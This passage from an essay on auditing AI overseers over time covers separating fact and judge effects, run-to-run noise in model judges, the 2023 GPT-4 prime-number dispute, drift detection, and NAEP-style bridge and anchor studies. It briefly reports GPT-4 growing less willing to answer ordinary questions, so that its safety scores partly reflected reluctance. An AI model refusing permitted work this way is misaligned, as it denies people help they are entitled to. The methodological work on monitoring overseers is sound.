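| Facts (F) | Attach the facts of 2024 or those of 2027 |
| Norms (N) | Attach the written policy of either year |
| Reading (R) | Keep the old wording, or add a sentence that explains it |
| Chance | Repeat the same run |

Norms are the hardest to vary. A company can swap one written policy for another, but most norms are unwritten, and auditors can't remove them from a trained model. For these, the comparison with a current human panel is still the best available evidence.

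### The two-by-two test

The simplest useful experiment varies the judge and the facts. In the invented audit, the snapshot approved 80 of the 200 requests in 2024 and the current overseer approved 108 in 2027, each relying on the facts it had. The auditors now write a fact sheet for each year and, assuming the snapshot still runs, give both sheets to both overseers:

| Approvals out of 200 | 2024 fact sheet | 2027 fact sheet |
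|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | 80 | 94 |
| Current overseer | 92 | 108 |

Starting from the snapshot with the 2024 sheet, the effects are:

- Facts: 94 − 80 = 14
- Judge: 92 − 80 = 12
- Interaction: (108 − 92) − (94 − 80) = 2

They add up to the 28 extra approvals. Half of the rise would have happened even if the company had kept the old overseer and given it the new facts.

The split depends a little on which sheet is used to compare the overseers. With the 2027 sheet, they differ by 108 − 94 = 14 approvals instead of 12. An auditor who wants to know whether the current overseer is laxer on today's requests should use the 14, because that sheet gives both overseers today's facts. Publishing all four counts lets readers make either comparison.

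A reliable estimate of the facts effect requires good fact sheets. The current overseer's later knowledge can still influence its verdicts on the 2024 sheet, which moves part of the facts effect into the judge effect. If the snapshot gives too little weight to true facts from after its cutoff, the facts effect comes out too small and the interaction too large. People also have to check whether the snapshot's 14 extra approvals are right.

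### What the four totals leave out

Each case now has four verdicts, and the pattern is more informative than the totals. Suppose that no verdict moved from approval to refusal anywhere in the test. The other 28 requests can then follow four patterns, and at least two quite different mixtures of them produce exactly the same totals:

| Snapshot, 2024 sheet | Snapshot, 2027 sheet | Current, 2024 sheet | Current, 2027 sheet | What it took to change the verdict | Mixture A | Mixture B |
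|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Approve | Refuse | Approve | New facts | 14 | 9 |
| Refuse | Refuse | Approve | Approve | New judge | 12 | 7 |
| Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Approve | Both together | 2 | 7 |
| Refuse | Approve | Approve | Approve | Either one | 0 | 5 |

In mixture B, the judge and the facts interact in 12 cases, but seven go in one direction and five in the other, so they largely cancel and leave the same net interaction of 2. An auditor who looked only at the totals would call the interaction negligible and never read those 12 cases.

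Like the original counts of 80 and 108, these totals don't show whether verdicts flipped in opposite directions. With the 2027 sheet, the overseers disagree on 14 cases if the current one keeps all 94 of the snapshot's approvals and approves 14 other requests. They disagree on 82 if the current one reverses 34 of those approvals and approves 48 other requests.

The number of flips also affects how far the result applies beyond the 200 cases. If the cases are a random sample of the overseer's work, the net difference has a 95% margin of error of about 7 approvals when 14 verdicts flipped, all in the same direction. With 82 flips, the margin is about 18, so the overseer's approval rate on all requests may not have risen. The auditors would still have good reason to investigate, because the overseer disagrees with its predecessor on 41% of the cases.

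### How many verdicts change by chance

People often change moral verdicts without any new information. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, had 288 people, nearly all British, judge six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five others. They judged each dilemma twice, about a week apart, with only the characters' names changed. On average, 14% of the answers crossed the midpoint of the seven-point scale, from "should do it" to "should not do it" or the reverse. Another 11% moved onto the midpoint or off it. Reversals were rarest (8%) for a surgeon who could kill a patient for the organs, and most common (20%) for diverting poisonous gas towards one worker instead of five.

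Most of these people had probably wavered rather than found a better argument. Those who reversed a judgment between the first two rounds were more likely than others to reverse one again in the third. Only about a fifth of the reversals came from people who said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their minds.

At a rate of 14%, one person who judged the 200 audit cases again after a week would reverse about 28 verdicts. That equals the net shift in the invented audit, although one person's reversals would go in both directions and mostly cancel in the total. These dilemmas are designed to be hard, so verdicts on ordinary audit cases might be more stable. But *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) reports similar rates in an older survey, in which 127 people said how far they agreed with general moral statements. Depending on the topic, 13% to 20%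 of answers reversed over two and a half years, and 10% to 15% over the following year. If people reverse nearly as many judgments after a week as after two and a half years, a changed verdict from one panel member is weak evidence that norms have moved.

The consistency of AI judges varies much more from model to model. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times on identical inputs, asking which of two answers to a prompt was better. Each judge's version was fixed, and its temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, was set to zero. Two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13% of the comparisons in one benchmark, and two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.94%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 9.71% on another benchmark. Ayyagari suspects that the disagreements come from how cloud services batch and route requests, but did not test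 this.

These rates give a rough idea of the noise in the two-by-two test, though approving a request is a different task from comparing two answers. If the overseers are as noisy as Gemini, two single runs over 200 cases will differ on about ten verdicts. Chance flips are equally likely to go either way, so the two totals will differ by no more than about 6 approvals 95% of the time. For a judge as noisy as Sonnet at its worst, the limit is about 9. The facts effect of 14 and the judge effect of 12 exceed both limits. The interaction combines the noise of all four totals, so its limit is about 9 even at Gemini's rate, and an interaction of 2 could easily be chance.

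Auditors should measure this noise for their own overseers, since other tests found much less consistency. On one benchmark in *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same judgment in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% at temperature one. If the company runs its overseer at a higher temperature in daily use, the audit should use that setting too and repeat each case more often.

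*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) gives an idea of how many repeats are enough. Two small OpenAI models compared 29 pairs of similarly good answers 50 times each at temperature one. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts went against its own majority on the same pair. Part of this variation came from the order of the answers, which Yagubyan shuffled between runs. A majority vote of 11 runs matched the majority of all 50 with 95% probability on average, and the most variable pairs needed 15. Running each of the 200 cases 11 times in each of the four cells would take 8,800 verdicts. As with a human panel, auditors should also store the share of approvals, because a fall from 11 approvals to 6 would leave the majority verdict unchanged.

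The noise can also change between versions. Ayyagari found that two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on 5.16% of the comparisons in the first benchmark, and two runs of its successor, Sonnet 4.6, on 3.57%. Auditors therefore need to run both overseers more than once. They should also mix the four conditions on the same days. In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) gave the same hundred or so tests to leading models every day for two weeks, and the daily variation was large enough to change the ranking. In an earlier trial, GPT-5.6 Sol may have become worse within days because OpenAI changed it after release. If auditors ran the snapshot one week and the current overseer the next, they could mistake such a change in the service for a judge effect.

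### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Even a clear judge effect doesn't establish how the judge has changed. A 2023 dispute shows how a badly balanced set of questions can make a new habit look like a lost ability.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. OpenAI had kept both available, so the researchers could give them the same questions. One task was to say whether a number such as 17,077 is prime. The right answer doesn't change, so new facts and norms can't explain a difference between the versions. In the first version of the paper, published in July 2023, GPT-4's accuracy on 500 of these questions fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Confino (2023) reported in *Fortune* that ChatGPT had gone from 98% to 2% on a simple maths problem.

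Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite". When they tested the models on 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In their view, neither version could do the task, and only the habitual guess had changed. They distinguished a model's capability, which comes from its long and expensive initial training, from its behaviour, which developers adjust often through fine-tuning.

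Chen and his co-authors then revised the paper and added 500 composite numbers to the test set. On the balanced set, they report that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. (A table in the revised paper gives 49.6% instead of 51.1% for GPT-4 in June, which doesn't affect the argument.) The June version of GPT-4 called 98.7% of the numbers composite, so it got about half right by giving nearly the same answer every time.

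The results from the paper's two versions can be combined to test the claim that the March model was only guessing. If it recognised 97.6% of the primes in the revised test too, that accounts for 488 of its 840 correct answers. The other 352 correct answers were for composites, so it got about 70% of the composites right, which a model that nearly always guessed "prime" could not do. But about two-thirds of the composites in the tested range end in an even digit or a 5, which makes them easy to recognise. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30 from their test. The March model could probably recognise the easy composites and guessed "prime" for the rest, which would fit both sets of results.

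Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore right that the fall from 97.6% to 2.4% was mostly a change in behavior, but the claim that only the guess had changed is slightly overstated. The March version could tell many composites from primes, while the June version called nearly every number composite, probably because it had stopped working through the problem. The average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4, even though the prompt included an instruction to think step by step. This made the model less useful to anyone using those instructions, but it isn't evidence that the model had lost the ability. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues nevertheless cite the fall from 84% to 51% as degraded performance, and they include GPT-3.5 in the decline, though it had improved.

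In another test in the same paper, one closer to an audit, Chen and colleagues wrote 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly. GPT-4 answered 21 of them in March and 5 in June, but a model that refused everything would have got a perfect score. GPT-4 had also become less willing to answer ordinary opinion surveys, so at least part of its apparent improvement in judgment may have been a general reluctance to answer.

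An audit set therefore needs both cases that the overseer should approve and cases that it should refuse, and the auditors should count approvals separately in each group. If approvals rise in both groups, the overseer has become more lenient. If they rise in the first group and fall in the second, it has become better at telling the two apart. Each group also needs some difficult cases, because an overseer can get the easy ones right from an obvious cue, as GPT-4 may have done with the last digit.

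### Finding the cases that moved

Auditors can't run a two-by-two test on people, because nobody can bring back the 2024 panel as it was. They can still look for cases whose approval rate changed differently from the rest. Testing agencies do this for exam questions, and the drifted items in the US military test came from models of the same family. In a simple version, each case has a position on a scale:

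ln(p_it / (1 − p_it)) = θ_t − b_it

Here p_it is the share of the panel that approves case i in year t. The left side is the log-odds of approval, which is zero when the panel splits evenly. θ_t is the panel's general leniency in that year, and b_it is how hard the case is to approve. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each case, subtract the 2024 log-odds from the 2027 log-odds. Call the result D_i.
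2. Average D_i over all cases to estimate how much more lenient the panel has become. The case's drift is d_i = D_i − average.
3. Flag every case whose drift is more than about three standard errors from zero. With n people in each panel, the standard error is roughly √(1/[n·p_i1(1 − p_i1)] + 1/[n·p_i2(1 − p_i2)]), where 1 and 2 stand for the two years.
4. Recalculate the average without the flagged cases, and repeat until the list of flagged cases stops changing.

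In an invented example, two panels of 100 people judge five requests by an AI agent. By 2027, many panel members no longer know what a fax tray is:

| Request | Approved in 2024 | Approved in 2027 | Change in log-odds | Drift, first pass | Drift, second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund a customer | 50% | 60% | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Delete old backups | 30% | 39% | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Share a calendar | 70% | 78% | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
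| Hire a contractor | 20% | 27% | 0.39 | 0.33 | −0.01 |
| Search the fax tray | 85% | 60% | −1.33 | −1.39 | −1.73 |

On the first pass, the average change is only 0.06, so the panel seems hardly more lenient than before. The auditors flag the dated fax case, which is four standard errors from that average. Without it, the average change is 0.40, a shift toward leniency large enough to raise an approval rate from 50% to 60%.

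The limit of three standard errors keeps false alarms rare. Among 200 cases that had not drifted, it would usually flag one or none by chance, while a limit of two standard errors would flag about ten.

The method suits panels better than a single overseer. Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the comparisons in Ayyagari's first benchmark. Unanimous verdicts give infinite values, as in Thurstone's paired comparisons, so an overseer this consistent would leave most cases without a usable position on the scale. Auditors could treat several different overseers as a panel, but they would need many, and models trained on similar data may all make the same mistake.

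### Goldstein's objection

In the example, the panel became more lenient by 0.40. The approval rates would be identical if the panel's standards had stayed the same and the four ordinary requests had each become easier to approve by the same amount, perhaps because the agents had become more reliable. As with the paired comparisons of offences, the scale has no fixed zero, because adding the same amount to the panel's leniency and to every case's difficulty leaves θ − b unchanged.

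Harvey Goldstein, a British statistician of education, argued in *Measuring Changes in Educational Attainment over Time* (1983) that attempts to measure whether schools were getting better relied on circular reasoning. Agencies find drifted questions by comparing them with questions they assume have stayed the same, but they choose those comparison questions by checking that they haven't drifted. If every question has become harder for reasons unrelated to schooling, this procedure flags none of them, and the agencies conclude that pupils have become less able.

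The procedure can flag the wrong cases. If a change in the law made 150 of the 200 audit requests easier to approve by the same amount, and the panel's standards stayed the same, the procedure would flag the other 50. The auditors would then remove the only cases that hadn't changed and conclude that the panel had become more lenient.

One reply is that the method can tolerate drift in almost half of the cases if it uses the median change instead of the average. In the example, the median is 0.40 on the first pass, before anyone has removed the fax case. This helps when drift is scattered, but Goldstein's difficulty is drift that most cases share, which shifts the median too.

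Auditors can also avoid this circularity by choosing the comparison cases on other grounds. They might pick 30 cases with invented facts and plain wording, and have reviewers confirm that nothing relevant to the cases has changed. If approval of those cases rises as much as approval of the rest, new facts probably didn't cause the rise. But the reviewers are also working in 2027, and may not notice a change in norms that they share.

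The auditors can instead report only that approval of the fax case fell relative to the other four requests. That is true whether or not the panel's general leniency changed. It is enough to find cases that need repair, but not to show whether people have become more permissive.

Auditors of AI overseers have a much better answer, which schools never had. The snapshot hasn't changed, so its leniency is the same in both columns of the two-by-two test. When it approves 94 requests with the 2027 sheet instead of 80, the auditors don't have to assume that most cases stayed the same. The test would work even if new facts had affected all 200. The objection still applies to norms, because the snapshot has only the norms of 2024 and can't show how people's norms have changed since. The auditors need human panels for that, and they have to choose which cases to treat as fixed and name them when they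 report the result.

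## Replacing cases when the earlier judges cannot be brought back

When auditors retire a case because too many people know it, or because no rewording can repair it, they need to replace it with a new case that the earlier judges never saw. Suppose a 2024 panel approved 40% of the old set and a 2027 panel approves 52% of a new one. The auditors can't compare the two rates, because the new cases may be easier to approve. They also can't solve this by asking the 2024 panel to judge the new cases, because its members may have changed their minds since then. The same problem arises if the old verdicts came from an AI overseer that its developer has since deleted.

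School-testing agencies face this difficulty whenever they renew a test, and they rely on bridge studies and anchor questions to deal with it. In a bridge study, equivalent groups take the old and new tests at the same time, so any difference in results, apart from chance, comes from the tests. Anchor questions (in an audit, anchor cases) appear unchanged in both tests, so that results on the two can be compared.

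### A bridge study in numbers

In an invented example, the majority of a 2024 panel approved 80 of 200 old cases, or 40%. In 2027 the auditors recruit a new panel and split it at random. One half approves 45% of the old set, and the other half approves 52% of the new set. The two halves should have the same standards, so the new cases seem 7 points easier to approve, and this difference is the link. In 2028 another panel judges only the new set and approves 55%. Subtracting the link gives 48% on the old scale, 8 points more than in 2024.

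Those 8 points combine a 5-point rise on the old set from 2024 to 2027 with a 3-point rise on the new set from 2027 to 2028, each measured on unchanged cases. The conversion is therefore correct only if approval of the old cases would also have risen by 3 points in the last year. It would be wrong if, for example, the new set had many cases about agents that spend money and people had become more relaxed only about those.

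Subtracting a fixed number of points also fails near the ends of the scale. If a strict panel approved 5% of the new set, the converted rate would be −2%. The auditors can avoid this by linking the log-odds of approval, the scale they used to look for drifted cases. The link is then 0.28, which still converts 55% to 48% but converts 5% to 3.8%.

### Equating and weaker links

Testing specialists reserve "equating" for the strictest kind of link between the scores of two tests. The two tests must measure the same thing equally precisely, and the conversion between their scores must be the same for every group of test-takers, so that nobody has a reason to prefer one test. A weaker link gives a conversion that is right on average for the people who took part, at the time they did.

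The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US government survey of what pupils know, has two tests that nobody could equate. The content of its "main" test changes with the curriculum, while its makers try to keep the "long-term trend" test constant. Kolen, in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, compared their science results for 1996. Among the oldest pupils, the median boy was ahead of the median girl by 0.35 units on the long-term test but by only 0.22 on the main test, where a unit is half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. A conversion that fitted all pupils on average would be too generous to one sex and too harsh on the other. (The main test samples pupils by school grade and the long-term test by age, which may explain part of the difference.)

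New audit cases will rarely meet the standard for equating either, because they involve new tools and new kinds of request. Suppose the 7-point link is an average of 2 points among younger panel members and 12 among older ones. The auditors can still use the 7-point figure, but only for later panels with the same mix of ages.

### How NAEP renewed its long-term test in 2004

NAEP's long-term test has measured the reading of 9-, 13- and 17-year-olds since 1971 and their mathematics since 1973. By 2004 many of its questions were more than 30 years old. NAEP's *Comparison of Bridge and Modified Assessments* describes how NAEP updated the test. The testers replaced reading passages about outdated issues, dropped "I don't know" as an answer, and removed the science and writing questions, which had shared booklets with reading and maths. They stopped using the audio tapes that had read out each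 maths question and set the pace for the whole room. They also began to offer accommodations to pupils with disabilities and pupils still learning English, many of whom could not take the old test without them.

So many changes at once could have shifted the scores even if pupils had not changed, so the testers randomly assigned pupils to the old test or the new one. About 14,000 pupils in each subject took the old test, and about 24,000 took the new one in reading and 22,000 in maths.

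The testers took care to give the old test as they had in 1999. Some reading booklets began with writing questions whose results would no longer be reported. The testers left these in because pupils might answer the reading questions differently if something else came before them. They replaced writing questions only at the end of a booklet, where the change could not affect earlier answers. The replacements were new reading questions, so some pupils answered old and new questions in one sitting, which strengthened the link.

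Without this bridge, the switch to the new test would have looked like a large improvement in reading. Nine-year-olds answered 54% of the multiple-choice reading questions correctly on the old test and 62% on the new one. The rates were 66% and 74% at age 13, and 73% and 78% at age 17. Pupils were assigned to the tests at random, so those who took the new one were not better readers. Either the new questions were easier, or the new format made them easier to answer. In maths, the rates on the two tests differed by at most about one percentage point.

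The testers then converted the new scores to the old scale:

1. In both groups, they set aside the pupils with disabilities and those still learning English. The remaining pupils were two random samples of the same population.
2. They found two numbers, A and B, so that A × score + B gave the remaining pupils on the new test the same average and the same spread as those on the old test. If m stands for an average and s for a standard deviation, A = s_old / s_new and B = m_old − A × m_new.
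3. They applied the same A and B to everyone who took the new test, including the pupils they had set aside.

After the conversion, the averages for all pupils were close:

| Subject and age | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, 9 | 219 | 216 |
| Reading, 13 | 259 | 257 |
| Reading, 17 | 285 | 283 |
| Maths, 9 | 241 | 239 |
| Maths, 13 | 281 | 279 |
| Maths, 17 | 307 | 305 |

Only the 3-point difference in reading at age 9 was statistically significant.

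### Why the matching averages prove little

The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs NAEP, concluded that the trend line could continue. But the overall averages are weak evidence for that. The second step had already made the averages equal for most pupils, so even if the new passages had been much harder, A and B would have offset the difference and the totals would still have come out close.

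NCES's *2004 Bridge Study* attributes the remaining differences only to pupils whom the old test would have excluded. The method nearly guarantees this conclusion, because only the pupils set aside in the first step could make the two averages differ. Some of those pupils had also taken the old test, without accommodations, and readers can't tell from the averages whether pupils like them found the new test harder.

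Results for subgroups are a stronger check. The testers matched only the combined average and spread, so boys, for example, could have done much worse on the new test while girls did better. NAEP compared groups by sex, race, region, and type of school and community, and found no measurable difference for nearly all of them. Nine-year-old boys scored 4 points lower on the new test in both subjects, and so did 17-year-olds at rural schools in maths. With this many comparisons, chance could produce a few such differences. The boys' lower scores might also reflect the newly included pupils.

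A comparison that finds "no measurable difference" can still miss a large one. Hispanic nine-year-olds averaged 205 in reading on the old test and 199 on the new one. This 6-point gap was twice the gap for all nine-year-olds, but it was not statistically significant, presumably because the group was small. Pupils still learning English may account for much of the gap. Even so, a 6-point error in the link between the tests would matter, because the average for all nine-year-olds had risen by only 11 points in 33 years. Auditors who compare subgroups should decide in advance how large a gap they would accept, and check that their panel is big enough to detect it.

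NAEP also had a small version of the auditors' problem with absent judges. A few of its questions required written answers, and the 2004 graders were not the people who had graded earlier rounds. The testers trained the new graders partly on answers from 1984, then had them regrade a fifth of the answers from 1996. The new grades matched the old ones for 72% to 80% of these answers, depending on the pupils' age, whereas two 2004 graders reading the same answer from the old test agreed 84% to 91% of the time. Even with training and a written scoring guide, the new graders did not fully reproduce the earlier standard.

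This hardly affected the trend in reading, since the old test had at most eight such questions at any age, but an audit consists entirely of judgments. Its auditors also can't train a new panel on the 2024 verdicts, because the panel would then no longer show what people think in 2027.

### Later doubts about the trend line

Edward Haertel, an education professor at Stanford, re-examined the 2004 link for the board that sets NAEP policy. In *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (2016), he points out that the 3-point gap in reading at age 9 was an average of very different gaps. The two tests differed by 1 point at the 90th percentile (264 and 263) but by 7 at the 10th (169 and 162). The new test included more pupils with disabilities, so its population was slightly different, mostly at the lower end.

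NAEP's later charts therefore show a break at 2004, with both results for that year. Readers can compare earlier rounds with the old test's 219 and later rounds with the new test's 216. This is more cautious than converting everything to one scale, and auditors could do the same by publishing both the 45% and the 52% for 2027. But comparing 2012 with 1999 still means comparing results from two different tests.

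Haertel also disputes the common belief that the test had stayed the same until 2004. The link for 17-year-olds' reading used 71 questions in 1980, 53 in 1984 and 87 in 1988. The test barely changed in the 1990s, but he argues that this made it increasingly obsolete and may have weakened its ability to measure change. The trend line has continued despite these problems, and LA School Report describes a more recent round in which nine-year-olds did better than in 2022.

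### The false decline of 1986

An earlier failure helps explain why the testers kept unused writing questions in the 2004 booklets. In 1986, NAEP's reading results fell sharply among 17-year-olds and less among nine-year-olds, while 13-year-olds improved slightly. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that NAEP's director found the falls unbelievable and said that if they were real, everyone would have noticed that the country had a reading problem. Other reading tests showed no similar decline. His staff checked the sampling and the statistics, and even considered whether the space shuttle Challenger's explosion on the day of the test had upset the pupils.

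The testers had reused questions from 1984, but had moved some of them to other places in the booklets and put them next to different questions. In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out mistakes in sampling and scaling. They could not rule out that changes in the test had caused the decline, and they could not estimate the effect of those changes from the existing data.

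*NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that a panel of experts blamed the declines on changes in the test's design and administration, but that one member, the Harvard education professor Jeanne Chall, objected that the declines were real.

To settle the question, the testers collected new data in 1988 by giving both the 1984 and the 1986 test to samples of pupils. This was a bridge study, done two years late. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) reports the analysis. *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) says the analysis found that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and was back at its 1984 level by 1988. Chall was therefore right that there had been some decline, but most of the sharp drop was probably due to the changed test. The researchers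 said they still did not fully understand the results.

The original results for 13-year-olds had shown a slight improvement, but the later analysis found a slight decline. The changes in the test had apparently raised scores at that age and lowered them at the other two, so no single correction would have worked for all pupils.

So an anchor case in an audit may not be the same case, even with identical wording, if its neighbours have changed. In O'Hara's study, the order of the stories also affected people's moral ratings, which is another reason to present each case in a separate session. Zwick and colleagues' report, best known for the advice "When measuring change, do not change the measure," recommends using new questions to measure long-term trends only after they have appeared in two consecutive assessments. Auditors could likewise include new cases in one round without counting the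 verdicts.

### How uncertain a link is

The 7-point link in the invented example is only an estimate. Suppose the auditors retire the new cases after the bridge study, to limit exposure, and draw 200 others of the same kind for 2028. The link must then hold for old-style and new-style cases in general, and not just for the 400 cases in the study. If each set is a random sample of independent cases, and the panel's majority either approves or refuses each case, the standard error of the link is

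√(0.45 × 0.55 / 200 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 200) ≈ 0.05

or 5 percentage points. This is the link error. The 95% margin is about 10 points, so the true link could be anything from about −3 to 17. The apparent rise of 8 points since 2024 may not have happened at all.

Recruiting more panel members does little to reduce this error, because the error comes from the choice of cases. Writing more cases helps only if they are independent. Auditors may learn little more from two hundred variations on ten stories than from the ten stories themselves.

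If the auditors give the same 200 new cases again in 2028, the error is smaller. They are then adding up changes that were each measured on the same cases, so how easy either set is to approve no longer matters. The remaining error comes from chance differences between panels and from cases whose verdicts shift by different amounts. This is a good reason to keep a set intact for as long as its cases are sound and unexposed.

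Each further renewal adds another link. When the links' errors are independent, their squares add up, so k links with an error of 5 points each have a combined error of 5 × √k points. After four links the combined error is 10 points, with a margin of about 20, so the auditors could not be sure that an apparent rise in approval from 40% to 58% on the original scale was real. Haertel warns of the same accumulation in NAEP, where the group that takes the old test in a bridge study is often much smaller than usual. The accumulated error affects comparisons between neighbouring rounds much less than comparisons over decades.

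### How anchor cases reduce the error

An anchor case is in both sets, so it can't make one set easier than the other. Only the cases that differ contribute to the link error. If a of the 200 cases are anchors, and the two halves of the panel would give the same verdicts on them, the error is about 5 × √(1 − a/200):

| Anchor cases | New cases | Link error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 5.0 points |
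| 50 | 150 | 4.3 points |
| 100 | 100 | 3.5 points |
| 150 | 50 | 2.5 points |

The first 50 anchors help surprisingly little. To halve the error, the auditors have to keep three-quarters of the set.

Auditors can still replace every case in stages. If they replace 50 of the original cases at each of four renewals, each link has an error of 2.5 points and all four together have an error of √4 × 2.5 = 5 points. Replacing all 200 cases at once would give the same total error, but replacing them in stages gives the auditors much more precise comparisons along the way. Shepard (2022), in *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations*, recommends small, frequent revisions to NAEP, partly because she considers comparisons over a few years more important than those over many decades.

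Gradual renewal can turn an audit set into a test of something else without anyone deciding that it should. Auditors should sometimes compare the newest set with the description of what the original was meant to cover, and start a new trend line if the two no longer match. Shepard reports that NAEP did this for its main science test in 2009, after adding topics such as space science. In the same year, a bridge study found the revised grade 12 maths test similar enough to the 2005 version to continue the existing trend line.

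Auditors can also use the anchors to check whether the random split happened to make one half of the panel more lenient than the other. If one half approves 50% of the anchors and the other 46%, the first half is probably a little more lenient, and the auditors can correct the link for the difference.

If the auditors never ran a bridge study, anchors may be the only link they have. Suppose the 2024 panel approved 20 of 50 anchors and the 2027 panel, which judged only the new set, approved 23. The later panel was 6 percentage points more lenient on the anchors, and the auditors can assume that the same difference applies to the other cases. If 5 verdicts changed to approval and 2 changed to refusal, the standard error of that difference is about 5 points. This method also assumes that the anchors have not drifted. A bridge study does not need that assumption, because both halves of its panel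 judge at the same time.

Anchors should resemble the whole set in topic, difficulty and the share of requests that people approve. Keeping only the cases with the clearest verdicts would make every panel look equally strict, because a moderate change in leniency hardly affects the approval rate of a case that 99% of people approve. Auditors may be tempted to keep these cases because they seem the most dependable.

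### How PISA reports its link error

PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, publishes a link error for each comparison between rounds. Its statisticians include it whenever they compare a country's results across years:

standard error of a change = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + link error²)

Here SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two averages. If both are 3 points and the link error is 4, the standard error of the change is 5.8 points. Leaving out the link error would give 4.2 points, and some changes would look significant when they were not.

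In its earlier rounds, PISA estimated the link error from its anchor questions. The statisticians measured how far each anchor's difficulty had shifted relative to the others, then divided the standard deviation of these shifts by the square root of the number of anchors. If the shifts vary between anchors, a different choice of anchors would have given a different link. Since 2015, they have instead reanalysed older results with the newer scaling and measured how much the countries' averages change.

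PISA does not add a link error when it compares countries within one round, because they all took the same test. Auditors can likewise compare two AI overseers on the 2028 set without a link. They need one only to compare either overseer's result with a result on the old set.

### When the old judge was a deleted model

A new human panel can stand in for an old one because both are samples of the same public, even if that public has changed. No group of judges is equivalent to a deleted AI overseer, because the overseer was not sampled from a population. There is also no particular reason to expect the panel's 7-point link to apply to that overseer. For example, the new cases may contain more technical detail, which reassured people but would have made the model more cautious.

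Auditors can still estimate how a deleted overseer would have judged the new set by giving both the old and new sets to several AI overseers that are still available. A model that keeps no memory between sessions can judge both sets, so the auditors don't need to split anything at random. Suppose the deleted overseer approved 40% of the old set, and three other overseers approve 2, 7 and 12 percentage points more of the new set than of the old. The deleted overseer would probably have approved between 42% and 52% of the new set. This estimate is rough, especially if the three models come from the same developer and tend to judge alike.

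The auditors can compare the current overseer with the deleted model much more reliably on the old cases, because the deleted model's verdicts on them are still on file and no link is needed. They should run the current overseer on these cases one last time before retiring them.

### Running the bridge study before the old set goes stale

A bridge study measures the old set as judges understand it on the day of the study. Suppose that in 2027 the old set includes 20 cases like the one about the fax tray. People who understood them would approve all 20, but this panel misreads them and refuses them all. Approval of the old set falls from 45% to 35%, and the link grows from 7 points to 17. In 2028, the 55% on the new set converts to 38% on the old scale. The auditors would report a fall of 2 points since 2024 instead of a rise of 8, and the error would carry over to every later comparison with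 2024.

They can repair this if they notice it and have kept the verdict on each case. The 2024 panel had approved all 20 of these cases, so without them it approved 60 of the remaining 180, or 33%. The 2027 panel approved 70 of the same 180, or 39%, which makes the link 13 points. The result for 2028 becomes 42%, a rise of about 9 points and close to the correct figure.

An old setting alone is not a reason to remove a case. One of the reading questions that NAEP retired in 2004 used an advertisement seeking children to deliver newspapers for $35 to $45 a month. More than 80% of 13-year-olds still answered each of the published questions about it correctly, probably because the advertisement contained all the information they needed.

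Science questions aged faster. Kolen mentions one about acid rain that became easier between 1978 and 1988, presumably because pupils had heard about acid rain in the news. Haertel recounts that by the 2004 renewal, much of the long-term science test was seriously out of date, and it was unclear how anyone could write comparable replacements. NAEP's board left science out of the renewal, and the long-term science results end in 1999.

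## Re-running stored AI overseers on new cases

Auditors who kept a 2024 snapshot of an AI overseer can use it to judge new cases they write in 2027. Their job is easier than that of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which could not find out how the pupils of the 1970s would have done on newly written science questions.

Suppose the auditors in the invented example write 200 new cases in 2027 and give them to both overseers. The snapshot approves 96 and the current overseer approves 116, a difference of 10 percentage points. Because both judged the same cases, the comparison has no link error, even if the new cases are easier to approve than the old ones. If 26 verdicts moved from refusal to approval and 6 moved the other way, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points, compared with about 10 when the auditors had to link two different sets.

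The stored snapshot also lets us compare the old and new sets. It approved 40% of the old cases and 48% of the new ones. Its standards can't have changed between the two sets, so the new cases are easier for it to approve. The 8-point difference applies only to this snapshot.

Testing agencies that rely on human graders usually do the reverse and have current graders re-mark old answers, as NAEP did in 2004. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) call this "trend scoring" in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*.

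### An essay scorer as the fixed judge

The nearest precedent comes from essay grading, where a scoring program stayed fixed while human scoring drifted. *Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score* (Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer, 2014) summarises work first presented in 2011 on the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school whose essays receive a score from 0 to 6. A person scored each essay, and so did e-rater, a program that uses eight features such as grammar, organisation and word length. ETS, which runs the GRE, used e-rater's score only to check the human score. When the two disagreed, ETS discarded e-rater's score and had another person read the essay.

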